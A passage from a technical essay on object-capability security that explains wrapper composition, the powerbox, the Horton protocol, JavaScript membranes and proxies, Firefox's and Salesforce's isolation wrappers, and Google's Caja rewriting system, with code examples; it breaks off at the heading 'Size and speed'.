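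If Alice's module wraps its limited writer in another forwarder with a budget of 100 and gives that to a helper, both limits apply to the helper. In a similar case Miller describes, one party puts a revocable wrapper around a channel that another party has already restricted. Both policies hold, although neither party knows about the other's. He concludes that policies often compose correctly without planning.

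This works when one wrapper sits inside another, since each can only remove authority, but it fails when one module holds several wrappers side by side. If Alice's module gets two writers for different tasks, each with a budget of 1,000 characters, it can write 2,000 characters unless both forwarders share one counter. A case that can be harder to spot is a module that holds the reader of a confidential log and the writer of a public one. Neither facet alone allows a leak, so someone who reviewed each wrapper separately would approve both, but the module can read from the confidential log and write to the public one.

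### Taming powerful interfaces

The programmer who wrote the log could build the facets into it. Programmers can't do this with the interfaces that a platform supplies, such as a browser's or an operating system's, which usually offer far more than a module should have. These interfaces need taming, so that untrusted code sees only a restricted version. In Van Cutsem's example, an application lets Bob's module print messages to the screen but withholds the file system and the program's environment settings. Joe-E tamed the Java library in this way, and Caja tamed the browser's interface to the web page.

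Taming is harder than building a facet, because someone has to judge an existing interface method by method, and its designers may never have considered restricting it.

The authority of existing programs can also be limited from outside. Miller describes Polaris, a system for Windows XP that runs unmodified programs such as Excel under separate user accounts with very little authority. Polaris can limit what Excel as a whole may do, but it can't make Excel give less authority to its parts, so every component and spreadsheet macro still shares whatever authority Excel has. For example, a malicious square-root function could overwrite the open file.

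### Grants that the user makes

In the examples so far, the application's author knew in advance what each module needed, but often only the user knows. If Bob's module offers to export the log, the author can't predict which file the user will want.

A dialog that gives the program only the file the user picks, like the word processor's, solves this. Programmers call such a dialog a powerbox. *The Powerbox* (NowhereMan, 2006), a short note on the GNU project's website, applies the idea to saving files as well as opening them.

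Sandstorm, a platform for web apps, extends the idea beyond files. An app that wants to add events to a calendar doesn't know which calendars the user has, or even which calendar app they use. It therefore asks for any object that offers certain calendar operations, and the user picks one from the powerbox. This choice replaces a yes-or-no permission prompt, and users can't click past it as they can past a prompt.

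When a user double-clicks a file, chooses it in a file dialog, or drags it onto a program, Polaris grants the program access to that one file. According to Miller, Polaris users regularly leave Excel's macros on because they no longer fear what a document might do. He gives no figures, and he worked on the related CapDesk project, a desktop written in E.

A powerbox has to hold all the authority that the user might want to grant. CapDesk, the powerbox for programs written in E, runs with all of its user's authority, so a flaw in it would expose all of that authority. The approach also depends on the user making a choice they would make anyway. An email program needs a connection to a mail server whenever it sends a message, but nobody picks the server each time. Miller has the user grant access to the server once, when setting up the program, and the program then keeps that access permanently.

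### Recording who used a delegated right

A message to an object doesn't identify its sender. If Alice's module shared its writer with another module, the application couldn't tell which of them had written a new log entry. Systems with access lists attach a user to every action, so an administrator can find out whom to blame and suspend that person's access. Miller, Donnelley and Karp, in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007), acknowledge that nobody had yet refuted this criticism of capabilities.

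The paper that introduces the Horton protocol argues that a system needs both limits on what users can do and records of who did what. A wiki can let strangers edit its pages because they can read the history but not change it, so someone can restore a damaged page. But to keep a vandal from returning, the wiki's operators have to know which edits were the vandal's. Horton adds such records to an object-capability system without changing the application's objects or the underlying system.

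Horton relies on sealer/unsealer pairs, which let an object pass through other hands unopened. A pair takes only a few lines of JavaScript:

```js
function makeSealerPair() {
  const contents = new WeakMap();
  function seal(value) {
    const box = harden({});
    contents.set(box, value);
    return box;
  }
  function unseal(box) {
    if (!contents.has(box)) throw new Error("wrong box");
    return contents.get(box);
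  }
  return harden({ seal, unseal });
}
```

A `WeakMap` is a table that uses objects as its keys. `seal` creates an empty object, the box, stores the value in the table with the box as its key, and returns the box. Someone who holds only the box can't get the value, because the box is empty. `unseal` looks the box up in the table, which only these two functions can reach. If Carol publishes `seal` and keeps `unseal` to herself, anyone can send her something that only she can open, much as with public-key encryption. The value can be a reference as well as text.

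In Horton, each party has such a pair, and the public half serves as their identity. Suppose Carol runs the log as a service, Alice's program uses it, and Alice wants Bob's program to use it too. Every message between two parties passes through a proxy on the sender's side and a stub on the receiver's side. Carol's stub for Alice bears Alice's identity, and Carol can record each request that arrives there as Alice's. When Alice's program sends Bob's program a message that contains its reference to the log, the following happens:

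1. Alice's proxy asks Carol's stub to create a new stub for Bob.
2. Carol's side creates one with Bob's identity on it, wraps it so that only Bob can open it, and returns it to Alice's proxy.
3. Alice's proxy sends the wrapped stub to Bob's side along with the message.
4. Bob's side unwraps the stub, creates a proxy for it that bears Carol's identity, and passes this proxy to Bob's program as if it were the log.

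From then on, Carol can record Bob's requests under his name. If he misuses the log, she can disable his stub without disabling Alice's. Bob can likewise stop using Carol's service if it proves unreliable.

The wrapping has to prevent two tricks by Alice. If her proxy could see the new stub, she could send requests through it, and Carol would blame Bob for them. Sealing the stub so that only Bob can open it would stop this, but anyone can seal a box for Bob, so Alice could substitute a fake stub, and Bob would blame Carol for whatever it did.

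Carol's side therefore seals a function, rather than the stub, for Bob. Bob's side opens the box and creates its own function to receive the stub. It seals that function so that only Carol can open it, and passes the sealed box to Carol's function. Carol's side opens the box and delivers the stub. If Alice had substituted her own function at the start, she would have a box that she couldn't open, and Bob would receive nothing.

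Alice could skip this procedure and share her own access to Carol's stub, but Carol would then blame her for everything Bob did, which gives Alice a reason to introduce him properly. "Bob" may also be another name for Alice, and Carol can't treat his misbehaviour as his alone until she has grounds to believe that he is a separate person. The paper doesn't explain how two parties first establish each other's identities, so Carol needs some other way to decide whether to deal with Alice.

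## Membranes: wrapping everything that crosses a boundary

As with the log's internal list, a caretaker fails if the object behind it gives out a reference to another live object. Suppose a web page loads a weather widget from an outside company, and the page's author wants to be able to cut the widget off later. In a browser, the object `window` leads to nearly everything on the page, including `document`, which represents the page's contents. The author puts a caretaker in front of `window` and gives it to the widget. The widget reads `document` through the caretaker and keeps the result, which is the real document. After the author switches the caretaker off, the widget can still rewrite the page through `document` and reach the real window through `document.defaultView`.

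A wrapper and the object behind it are separate objects, so whatever the inner object gives out, including itself, comes out unwrapped. Van Cutsem and Miller (2010), in *Proxies*, call this an instance of the "two-body problem". The membrane Miller describes keeps two parties apart even if both are trying to stay connected.

### Miller's algorithm

This E code follows Miller's `makeMembrane`, with some names changed and a gate that only closes:

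```
def makeMembrane(root) {
    var open := true
    def wrap(inner) {
        if (Ref.isData(inner)) { return inner }
        def wrapper {
            match [verb, args] {
                if (!open) { throw("revoked") }
                def safeArgs := map(wrap, args)
                wrap(E.call(inner, verb, safeArgs))
            }
        }
        return wrapper
    }
    def gate {
        to close() { open := false }
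    }
    return [wrap(root), gate]
}
```

The variable `open` is the only switch. The function `wrap` takes a value about to cross the boundary, and `Ref.isData` tests whether it is pure data, such as a number or text. Data passes through unchanged. Miller calls it "irrevocable knowledge", because nobody can take a number back from a program that has read it.

For any other value, `wrap` creates a new object. Its `match` clause accepts every message and puts the name in `verb` and the arguments in `args`. If the membrane is still open, `map(wrap, args)` wraps each argument, `E.call` sends the message to the real object, and the last line wraps the answer and returns it. `makeMembrane` then wraps the object its caller supplied and returns the wrapper together with the gate. Every wrapper comes from the same call to `makeMembrane` and reads the same `open` variable, so one assignment switches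 them all off.

This differs from a caretaker only in the test for data and the two extra uses of `wrap`. Wrapping the answers solves the problem with `document`. Wrapping the arguments prevents a less obvious leak. If Bob could pass Carol an unwrapped object of his own, Carol could call a method on it with herself as the argument, and Bob would have a direct reference to her. With a membrane, Carol receives only a wrapper for Bob's object, and when she calls it, the membrane wraps any object she passes. Van Cutsem and Miller's JavaScript version also wraps thrown errors, which can carry references out as they can in Java.

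Like a caretaker, a membrane is ordinary code that Alice can write herself. Miller considers this an advantage over systems that put all their access control into the platform, where every new rule adds code that everyone has to rely on. Only Alice relies on her membrane, and a bug in it can expose only the access she put behind it.

### Three calls through a membrane

In JavaScript, the page's author wraps `window` in a membrane and gives the result to the widget as `w`. The widget's code contains these lines:

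```js
const doc = w.document;
doc.addEventListener("click", onClick);

function onClick(event) {
  const clicked = event.target;
}
```

1. The widget reads `w.document`. The membrane fetches the real document, sees that it is not data, and returns a wrapper for it.
2. The widget asks the document to call `onClick` whenever the user clicks. The text "click" passes through, but `onClick` is a function, so the real document receives and stores a wrapper for it.
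3. The user clicks, and the browser calls the stored wrapper with an event object that describes the click. This call goes from the page to the widget, so the event is now an argument on its way across. The membrane wraps it and calls `onClick`, and reading `event.target` gives the widget a wrapper for the element the user clicked.

If the event in step 3 arrived unwrapped, `event.target.ownerDocument` would be the real document, and the work in step 1 would be wasted. When the author closes the membrane, `w`, `doc`, the event and the element all stop working for the widget. The page also stops running the widget's code, because the browser's next call to the stored wrapper throws an error.

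For widget code loaded at run time, Van Cutsem and Miller suggest wrapping `eval`, the JavaScript function that runs text as code. Any object the loaded code creates is then on the far side of the membrane from the start, as long as the code is in a safe subset of the language.

### Keeping objects recognisable

The E code creates a new wrapper each time a value crosses, and this breaks ordinary programs. In JavaScript, `===` tests whether two references lead to the same object. A widget that read `w.document` twice would get two wrappers, so `w.document === w.document` would be false. Removing an event handler would also fail, without any warning. When the widget called `doc.removeEventListener("click", onClick)` to stop reacting to clicks, the browser would receive a new wrapper for `onClick`, find no match among the functions it had stored, and leave the old handler in place.

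Objects that cross the membrane and then return also cause trouble. Suppose the widget creates a paragraph with `doc.createElement("p")` and adds it to the page with `doc.body.appendChild(p)`. The widget's `p` is a wrapper. If the membrane wrapped it a second time on the way back, the browser would reject it, because `appendChild` accepts only real elements.

A membrane therefore has to give each object one permanent wrapper and remove that wrapper when the object returns to its own side. Van Cutsem and Miller propose two tables, one from objects to their wrappers and one from wrappers to their objects. The code is shorter if each table serves one direction of travel instead:

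```js
const toWidget = new WeakMap();
const toPage = new WeakMap();

function cross(value, there, back) {
  if (isPrimitive(value)) return value;
  if (there.has(value)) return there.get(value);
  const wrapper = makeWrapper(value, there, back);
  there.set(value, wrapper);
  back.set(wrapper, value);
  return wrapper;
}
```

The call `cross(value, toWidget, toPage)` sends a value from the page to the widget, and swapping the two tables sends a value the other way. When the document first crosses, `toWidget` has no entry for it, so the function creates a wrapper. It stores the wrapper under the document in `toWidget` and the document under the wrapper in `toPage`. The next time the document crosses, the lookup returns the same wrapper. If the widget passes the wrapper back, the lookup in `toPage` returns the real document.

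Ordinary tables would make the program use more and more memory, because a table keeps everything in it alive and every click sends another event across. An entry in a `WeakMap` doesn't keep its key alive, and it keeps its value alive only while something else in the program can reach the key. The second rule is needed because each wrapper refers to the object it wraps. Without it, each value in `toWidget` would keep its own key alive, and the entry would never go away. JavaScript had no such table in 2010, and Van Cutsem and Miller wrote that without one, a membrane could not preserve identity unless it leaked memory.

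### Proxies and frozen objects

JavaScript had no standard equivalent of E's `match` clause. Van Cutsem and Miller proposed proxies to fill the gap, and a revised version became part of the language in 2015. A proxy is an object whose behaviour comes from a second object, its handler. The handler's methods, called traps, run when code operates on the proxy. Reading `p.x` runs the `get` trap, assigning to it runs `set`, and deleting it or listing the proxy's properties runs others.

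The 2010 design had twelve traps, and a membrane has to check its switch in each one. To avoid writing the check twelve times, Van Cutsem and Miller make the handler itself a proxy. The JavaScript engine only uses a handler to look up a trap and call it, so a single `get` trap on the handler can do the check for every operation.

Some operations have no trap. For example, a proxy can't influence the result of `===`, because programmers rely on that operator to give consistent answers and because comparing two objects should not give either one access to the other.

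Frozen objects were harder to accommodate. Freezing a JavaScript object fixes its properties permanently, and careful code depends on this. For example, a host might check that a frozen settings object contains a safe web address, then read the address again later. A proxy that falsely claimed to be frozen could return a different address the second time. The 2010 design prevented this by making any attempt to freeze a proxy either fail or permanently turn the proxy into an ordinary object that no longer used its handler. But a membrane would then have lost control over reads from any wrapper that became frozen.

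In the version that JavaScript adopted, each proxy has a target, and the engine checks the traps' answers against it. If the target has a property that can never change, `get` must return exactly that property's value, or the engine throws an error. A simple membrane breaks this rule:

```js
const page = Object.freeze({ document });
const p = new Proxy(page, {
  get: (target, name) => wrap(target[name])
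});
p.document;   // TypeError
```

The frozen object contains the real document, the trap returns a wrapper for it, and the engine refuses the answer because the two are different objects. Membranes get round this with a shadow target, a dummy object that takes the place of the real one:

```js
const shadow = {};
const q = new Proxy(shadow, {
  get: (target, name) => wrap(page[name])
});
q.document;   // a wrapper for the document
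```

The engine now compares the answer with `shadow`, which has no `document` property to conflict with it. If the widget's code tests whether `q` is frozen, the membrane first copies the properties onto the shadow, with wrappers in place of the real values, and freezes the shadow. After that, the engine accepts only those same wrappers, which a membrane that preserves identity would return anyway. Closing the membrane still works on frozen objects because traps may throw an error at any time. The shadow must be the same kind of object as the real one, because a proxy can be called only if its target is a function.

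### What wrapping costs

Van Cutsem and Miller timed an early version of proxies in the engine then used by Firefox. Ordinary objects ran at about the same speed as before proxies were added. On a proxy that only forwarded operations, reading a property took 1.87 times as long as on a plain object, assigning one 1.80 times, and calling a function 1.29 times. Listing an object's properties slowed the most, taking 2.53 times as long. They cautioned that the prototype was not optimised, and after sixteen years of work on JavaScript engines the figures are mainly of historical interest. The figures also understate the slowdown from a membrane, which looks up objects in tables and creates new wrappers as well as forwarding each operation.

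Slow wrappers later caused problems in real web pages. In Mozilla's *Calling another compartment's Array constructor is too slow*, a bug report about Firefox, a developer describes a call through one of the browser's wrappers as "much slower than a normal function call". Some of the slowdown is unavoidable, since creating an array this way also means creating a wrapper for it. Neither this report nor later ones from Firefox's developers can be used to estimate how much membranes slow programs in general, because that depends on how often a program crosses the boundary. Code that reads one object and then computes for a second loses almost no time, while code that goes through a long list of wrapped items is slowed by each one.

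### Distortions

A membrane that forwards everything unchanged is useful only for revocation, but its author can add other rules for what crosses the boundary. Programmers call the resulting changes in behaviour "distortions".

With an allow-list, the widget can read `document` from the wrapped window, but properties that are not on the list appear not to exist. If the widget adds a property to a page element, the membrane can store it where only the widget's side finds it, so two components can label the same element without clashing. Another membrane might log every call and change nothing. A membrane can also check contracts, such as a rule that a certain function must receive text and return a number. Because every value crosses through the membrane, it can report which side supplied the one that broke the rule.

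All of these hold something back, stop the program, or only observe. Membranes that change values tend to cause more trouble. Suppose the page's author wants the widget to see a false address for the page. The widget can read the address from `window.location`, `document.location` and `document.URL`, and links on the page reveal parts of it. Unless the author finds all of these, the widget will get conflicting answers and may fail in code that has nothing to do with addresses. If the membrane instead threw an error when the widget tried to read the address, the widget's programmer would see immediately what had gone wrong.

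### Firefox's wrappers

Firefox has used membranes for years to separate web pages from each other and from the browser itself. Much of the browser's interface is JavaScript that runs with full privileges, so a web page that took control of this code could take over the user's computer. Mozilla's *Script Security*, part of Firefox's developer documentation, describes how the browser sorts objects into areas of memory called compartments, which are different from the compartments of Hardened JavaScript. Code can use objects in its own compartment directly, but it reaches objects in other compartments through proxies called cross-compartment wrappers. The kind of wrapper depends on the relation between the two compartments. In the table, "origin" means the combination of protocol, domain and port that a page comes from.

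| Code that wants access | Object it wants | Wrapper | What the code can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Page of the same origin | Transparent | Everything |
| Web page | Page of another origin | Cross-origin | Use a few properties of the window and its location |
| Browser's own code | Web page | Xray | Use the object in its original form |
| Web page | Browser's own code | Opaque | Nothing |

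Firefox chooses each wrapper for a particular pair of compartments, so it doesn't need to check who is calling each time. Unlike in an object-capability program, what a page may do with a reference depends on the page's origin, and the browser chooses a wrapper to suit the page that receives it.

The Xray wrapper is a distortion that protects privileged code from objects that a web page has tampered with. Mozilla's *Xray Vision* gives the example of `window.confirm`, which asks the user to choose "OK" or "Cancel". A web page can replace this function with one that always returns true. Browser code that called it to approve a payment would proceed as if the user had agreed. Through an Xray wrapper, the browser code gets the original function. Firefox keeps the official state of page elements in C++, out of the page's reach, and the wrapper reads that state directly instead of filtering out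 the page's changes.

Plain JavaScript objects and arrays have no such second copy, so Firefox needs separate rules for them. It shows privileged code their simple values but hides their functions, since calling one would run the page's code. Privileged code can waive the protection on an object when it needs properties the page has added. The waiver extends to everything reached through that object, so waiving protection on the window also waives it on the document.

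Firefox used to give every global object its own compartment, so a page with ten embedded frames had eleven compartments. Scripts in frames of the same origin had to reach each other through transparent wrappers, which enforced nothing. De Mooij (2018), in *Same-compartment realms*, a post to the developers of Firefox's JavaScript engine, called the overhead "a serious performance cliff". Since version 67, Firefox has merged web pages' compartments of the same origin within a group of tabs, a solution jorendorff set out in *Support multiple globals per compartment (same-compartment realms)*. The merger removed only transparent wrappers, and the ones that enforce security remain. Xray vision still helps to separate browser extensions from the pages they work on, according to MDN's *Share objects with page scripts*.

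### Salesforce's two systems

Customers of Salesforce's business software build pages from components, often from different suppliers. Each component belongs to a namespace and should not be able to interfere with components in other namespaces on the same page. Salesforce's first protection, Lightning Locker, gave components "secure wrappers" for `window`, `document` and page elements, and let each component use only the elements it had created. Its successor, Lightning Web Security, runs each namespace in a separate JavaScript environment, where a library can alter global objects without affecting other namespaces.

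According to Salesforce's *How Lightning Web Security Compares to Lightning Locker*, Locker's wrappers could reduce performance and stopped some third-party libraries from working, and Lightning Web Security uses distortions instead. Salesforce seems to have given up only Locker's kind of wrapper, not membranes altogether. Snyk's *@locker/distortion vulnerabilities*, a package index entry, describes the package as containing "near-membrane distortions" for Lightning Web Security. Near-membrane is a library that connects a host environment to a sandboxed one. A copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, another package index, describes proxies on both sides of the boundary.

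Distortions that alter values can work when the membrane makes the same change to reads and writes. Salesforce's *How Lightning Web Security Works* explains that if a component in the namespace `c` sets a cookie named `foo`, the browser stores it as `LSKey-c$foo`. Components in `c` can still use the short name, and other namespaces can't read the cookie. However, any code that looks for the cookie on the server has to use the longer name.

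Other distortions surprise programmers. Salesforce's *Security Anti-Patterns in Lightning Web Components* (2026) begins with a component that passes its tests and then returns wrong data to real users, without an error or a warning. Salesforce blames developers for misunderstanding what the system does. That may be right, but developers would have learned what they had misunderstood if the system had raised an error.

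A more serious weakness, from an object-capability point of view, is that the system blocks or modifies only the browser functions on a list. Salesforce's *Look Up Distortion Details in Lightning Web Security Distortion Viewer* confirms that a function not on the list keeps its native behaviour. Salesforce therefore has to identify every dangerous function, including new ones that browsers introduce. Joe-E's verifier instead rejects library methods that nobody has approved, so an oversight there usually results in a missing feature.

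Both systems are still in use. In September 2026, the preview of Salesforce's *Security for Lightning Components* covered both Lightning Locker and Lightning Web Security, but called Locker the "legacy architecture".

### What a membrane cannot stop

As with a caretaker, closing the membrane does not erase text the widget has already read or undo changes it has made to the page. If the page gives the widget a password or an off-line capability, the membrane passes the string through as data. Closing the membrane then does not stop the widget from using that string by another route, if it has one.

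The membrane also covers only the references that pass through it. If the page's author puts the real `document` in a variable that the widget can read, the widget can bypass the wrapper. JavaScript's built-in objects create the same problem by default. When both sides share one `Array.prototype`, from which all arrays inherit, the widget can attach an object to it that the page's code can then read from any array without going through the membrane. The widget could also replace a built-in method and receive whatever the page's code passes to it. Firefox and Lightning Web Security avoid this by giving each side its own built-in objects, while Hardened JavaScript freezes a shared set.

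A membrane also can't prevent denial of service, because both sides normally share one thread and one memory, like objects in an E vat. If the widget enters an endless loop, the author can't close the membrane, because the code that would close it never runs.

Finally, a membrane can't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the JavaScript engine to read and write memory directly, without using any reference. *Mohabi* (Sharma, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of Firefox that sandboxes the engine itself, so that bugs in it can't affect the rest of the browser.

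## Caja: rewriting untrusted JavaScript into a safe subset

A membrane protects a web page only if the widget behind it has no other way to reach the page, and in 2008 every JavaScript script had several other ways. Caja, a Google project named after the Spanish word for "box", tried to block them without requiring browser changes by translating a widget's code into a safer form before the browser ran it.

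In *Google Caja*, the developer Ihab Awad traces his part in the project to an interface that let users drag one object onto another, such as a bakery onto a map of the neighbourhood. He couldn't work out whose access list the drag should change. He then heard Miller and two colleagues from HP Labs present object capabilities, under which the drag gives one object a reference to the other. After Miller joined Google, he and Awad began work on Caja with Mike Samuel, who already had a prototype for adding extensions to Google Calendar.

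### A choice between everything and an iframe

In 2008, a page's author could include a stranger's program, such as a weather gadget, with an ordinary `<script>` tag. The gadget then had all the page's authority. In their talk *On the (Same) Origin of Scripties*, Caja developers Nagra and Samuel (2010) explain that the gadget could change the page's cookies, read forms before the user submitted them and intercept whatever the user did.

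The author could instead put the gadget in an iframe, which shows a separate page inside the first. If the gadget came from another origin, the browser kept its script from accessing the surrounding page, but the two could no longer work closely together. Willison (2008), in *7 posts tagged “opensocial”*, noted that a gadget in an iframe could still redirect the whole window, for example to a fake login page.

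Web apps that displayed strangers' documents usually removed the scripts. *Caja* (Miller, Samuel and colleagues, 2008), the language's draft specification, explains that a script in an email would run inside the webmail page, so just opening the message could delete the user's inbox. It also argues that filtering out scripts makes documents safe but removes their interactive features.

Yahoo wanted to run outside developers' scripts, and in December 2008 it opened My Yahoo and Yahoo Mail to their applications. West observes in *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja* that the company couldn't assign engineers to review thousands of applications by hand.

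Nagra and Samuel argue that the social networks that give outside developers the most authority will grow, although a large network can neither trust those developers nor foresee every attack. They recommend putting a layer of software between the gadget and the browser so that the network can reverse the principle of least authority, granting authority freely and reducing it once the network understands a threat.

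### Why the JavaScript of 2008 was hard to secure

Browsers then followed ES3, the third edition of the ECMAScript standard. In *From E to EcmaScript and back again*, Miller ranks it among the hardest object-oriented languages to secure. All scripts on a page shared one global environment, so any script could read and replace the others' top-level variables. They also shared built-in objects such as `Array.prototype`, which any script could change.

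Any code with a reference to an object could change its properties. ES3 made some built-in properties read-only, but it gave programmers no way to do the same for their own objects. A function could hide its local variables, as in the log's final version, but most programmers kept an object's state in ordinary properties and reached it through the keyword `this`. Inside a function, `this` usually means the object on which the caller invoked the function, and an attacker can exploit that:

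```js
function Account(owner, describe) {
  this.pin_ = "4821";
  this.owner = owner;
  this.describe = describe;
}
var a = new Account("Ann", function () { return this.pin_; });
a.describe();   // "4821"
```

By convention, the underscore in `pin_` marks a property that outside code should leave alone. An attacker can reach it without writing `a.pin_` by supplying a function that mentions `this.pin_`. The constructor stores that function on the account, and calling it as `a.describe()` makes `this` the account. Forgetting `new` was worse, because a plain call to `Account` made `this` the global object, so the function worked on the whole page's environment.

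Browser makers could also add properties to the built-in objects and still comply with the standard. Some had put `eval` on the object that all others inherit from. Scripts often couldn't detect such additions by listing an object's properties. Caja's developers therefore had to allow only known properties, rather than just delete the features they knew were dangerous, and this meant checking property names while the program ran.

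### One script through the cajoler

The gadget's author wrote more or less ordinary JavaScript. A program on a server, which the developers called the cajoler, checked it and produced new JavaScript, and the page loaded this output together with a library, `caja.js`. Suppose a weather gadget contains this script:

```js
var show = function (city) {
  panel.text = forecasts[city];
};
show("Oslo");
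```

The cajoler first rejects what it can from the text of the code alone. It rejects the `with` statement, which makes it unclear what a variable name refers to, and any name that ends in two underscores. Outside an object's own methods, it also rejects names that end in one underscore, so it would reject `a.pin_`. It would reject the attack on `Account` too, because an anonymous function that mentions `this` may appear only in a few places, such as the definition of an object's methods.

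This script passes, and the cajoler rewrites it to roughly the following:

```js
___.loadModule(function (___, IMPORTS___) {
  var panel = ___.readPub(IMPORTS___, "panel");
  var forecasts = ___.readPub(IMPORTS___, "forecasts");
  var show = ___.primFreeze(___.simpleFunc(function (city) {
    ___.setPub(panel, "text", ___.readPub(forecasts, city));
  }));
  ___.asSimpleFunc(show)("Oslo");
});
```

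The object `___` is Caja's library. The cajoler has replaced every property access in the script with a call to one of the library's functions, because it can't determine in advance what `city` will contain. If an attacker set `city` to "constructor", the original script would read `forecasts["constructor"]`, which is JavaScript's built-in `Object` function. The constructor of that function is `Function`, which turns any text into code with access to the whole page.

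`readPub` prevents this by making a series of checks:

1. If the name ends in an underscore, it returns `undefined`.
2. If the library has already marked the property as readable, it returns the value.
3. If the object is not a plain record or array, it returns `undefined`.
4. If the object only inherits the property, it also returns `undefined`. The attack stops here, because `forecasts` inherits `constructor` and has no such property of its own.
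5. Otherwise, it marks the property as readable, to speed up later reads, and returns the value.

The library stores these marks as hidden properties whose names end in three underscores. Caja reserves these names partly because a gadget that could set such properties could mark anything as readable.

`primFreeze` makes the function `show` unchangeable. Otherwise, two gadgets that had both received it could exchange messages by attaching properties to it.

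The script never declares `panel` or `forecasts`, so the cajoler turns them into properties of `IMPORTS___`, an object the page supplies. It serves the same purpose as the table passed to E's loader. Each gadget gets its own `IMPORTS___`, so a weather gadget can't look up the variables of one that handles the user's bank account. A page that wants two gadgets to communicate can put the same mutable object in both.

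Caja makes two exceptions to the isolation between gadgets. Any gadget can read the time through `Date`, which helps gadgets signal each other by varying how fast their code runs. Any gadget can also call `Math.random`, and on some browsers it might infer from the results how often other code has called it. Miller and colleagues kept both despite these concerns. They claim that gadgets are otherwise isolated unless someone gives them references to the same mutable object. Their draft doesn't prove this, although other researchers later proved isolation for a subset based on Caja.

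Caja's designers wanted it to be a "fail-stop subset", in which a script either behaves as it would without Caja or fails. The cajoler may reject the script, or the script may throw an error or get `undefined` for a protected property. The designers list several exceptions. For example, reading a method from an object gives a wrapper that works only with that object, so a script that checks whether two accounts share a method gets a different answer than it would without Caja.

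### Cajita, the subset without "this"

Much of Caja's complexity comes from `this`. The specification therefore defines a smaller language inside it, Cajita ("little box"), which omits the keyword and the inheritance built on it. Cajita also drops features that often confuse programmers, such as the `==` operator, which converts values before comparing them. Objects keep their state in local variables, as in E. The visit counter looks like this:

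```js
function makeVisitCounter() {
  var visits = 0;
  return caja.freeze({
    record: function () { return visits += 1; }
  });
}
```

The count is safe for the same reason as in E, and freezing the object stops other code from replacing `record`. Cajita doesn't need rules about how code may call a function, because a caller can't make a function act on the wrong object if the function never mentions `this`.

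Miller and colleagues recommend Cajita for new code and offer the rest of Caja for porting old code. Cajita is also small enough that a browser can translate it without a server. The specification includes `cajitaEval`, a safe replacement for `eval` that takes the text of a program and a table of imports.

The drawback was memory use, since every counter has its own copy of `record`, whereas ordinary JavaScript objects can share one copy of each method. Awad (2008), in *Cajita optimization strategy proposal*, reports that the team behind the Lively Kernel, a programming environment, worried about this because their `Point` objects held little data but had dozens of methods. He proposed storing each function's variables in arrays, so that closures could share them.

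Other contributors doubted it would help. David-Sarah Hopwood expected it to be slower and use more memory, because the browsers of the day would have to clean up a new array after every function call. Another contributor, Felix, compared the speed of access by position and by name. He found almost no difference in Internet Explorer 7, while Opera was faster with names for some operations. These tests timed single operations, so they don't measure how much slower a whole gadget became.

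Awad hoped to make Cajita fast enough to be the only language whose safety the team had to guarantee. They could then support older styles of JavaScript through a second language, Valija, which they would translate into Cajita. A bug in that translation might break a gadget but could not give it more authority than Cajita allowed.

### Taming the page

A gadget has to display something to be useful. The browser represents a page as a tree of objects called the Document Object Model (DOM), with one object, or node, for each paragraph, image or button. As in the membrane example, a gadget given a single real node or event object could reach the whole document from it.

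Caja gave gadgets wrappers in place of DOM nodes. The wrappers let a gadget move from a node to its parent only within the gadget's own part of the page. They removed anything unsafe from HTML the gadget set before passing it to the browser, and they could rewrite the URLs of images and other files to go through a proxy server. They also prevented the gadget from sending the window to another site.

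The cajoler processed the HTML in the gadget's original file. West shows a search form with a button that runs the gadget's code when clicked. In the cajoled version, a series of JavaScript calls builds the form, the browser no longer submits it directly, and a click goes first to a Caja function. West understood the reason but disliked the result, because anyone who had turned off JavaScript would see no form.

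A page's author decides what each gadget receives. Based on an example that Nagra posted in 2013, a page might load the weather gadget like this:

```js
caja.load(box, policy, function (frame) {
  frame.code("https://gadgets.example/weather.html", "text/html")
       .api({ showCity: caja.tame(caja.markFunction(showCity)) })
       .run();
});
```

`box` is the part of the page where the gadget can draw, and `policy` determines which web addresses it can load. The `api` call gives the gadget one of the page's own functions, `showCity`, through a wrapper. When a developer reported that a gadget failed after he added the jQuery library, jas (2012), replying for the project, noted that the developer's own page blocked the gadget from loading anything from outside.

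The wrappers were the heaviest part of Caja. Bruant (2013), in *A lighter, more easily deployable version of Caja*, asked the developers whether a smaller version was possible. Kevin Reid, who wrote Domado, the later version of the wrappers, replied that much of their weight came from copying the DOM's exact behaviour. For instance, some lists of nodes update whenever the page changes. Few programs rely on this, but those that do break in odd ways without it. Reid also said that Caja had once tried to be more of its own platform, and that users didn't want one.

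### Checking code instead of rewriting it

Two other systems required more work from gadget developers. Facebook's FBJS offered a limited set of JavaScript-like functions. *Yahoo!/Google Caja Javascript Sandbox* (2009), by Metablocks, a company that built applications for Yahoo, calls Caja more flexible. It adds that some developers preferred Facebook's limited set because it worked, whereas Caja accepted ordinary JavaScript that then didn't quite run. Douglas Crockford's ADsafe, which inspired the design of Cajita, also gave gadgets wrapped objects, but it accepted or rejected scripts according to a set of rules instead of rewriting them. West preferred ADsafe, arguing that it was more elegant and would be as safe as Caja if its rules were sound. Its disadvantage for a company like Yahoo was that developers had to write code specifically for it, while Caja could take much of the code they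 already had.

The next edition of the standard, ES5, made it possible to accept ordinary code with far less rewriting. A script can opt into its strict mode, which forbids `with` and no longer makes `this` the global object in a plain function call. A program can also determine which variable each name refers to from the text of a strict script. ES5 also added `Object.freeze`, which Awad credits to Miller's work on the standards committee. Connolly (2009) wrote on a W3C mailing list that strict mode evidently borrowed from Caja and similar projects.

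Miller describes a script, `initSES.js`, that prepares an ES5 browser for untrusted code. It corrects or removes unsafe features, replaces `eval` and `Function` with safe versions, and freezes the built-in objects that all code shares. Because frozen objects can't be changed, the gadget's code no longer needs a check at every property access. Nagra and Samuel write that this change turns their transformer into a verifier.

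Many people still used browsers that supported only ES3, so the team built a translator called ES5/3, which emulated ES5 using ES3 features. According to Caja's *DifferencesBetweenES5Over3AndES5* (2015), a page on the project's wiki, ES5/3 was meant to replace Valija, and a version with frozen built-in objects would replace Cajita. Gadgets could then use one language on every browser, apart from differences such as the ban on names ending in two underscores.

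Caja still did some rewriting even in modern browsers. In a normal page, one script's top-level variables are visible to the next script, and gadgets relied on this. Reid explained in 2013 that Caja rewrote scripts in the browser to imitate this behavior. By then, the server was mostly a proxy for files from other sites.

### Size and speed

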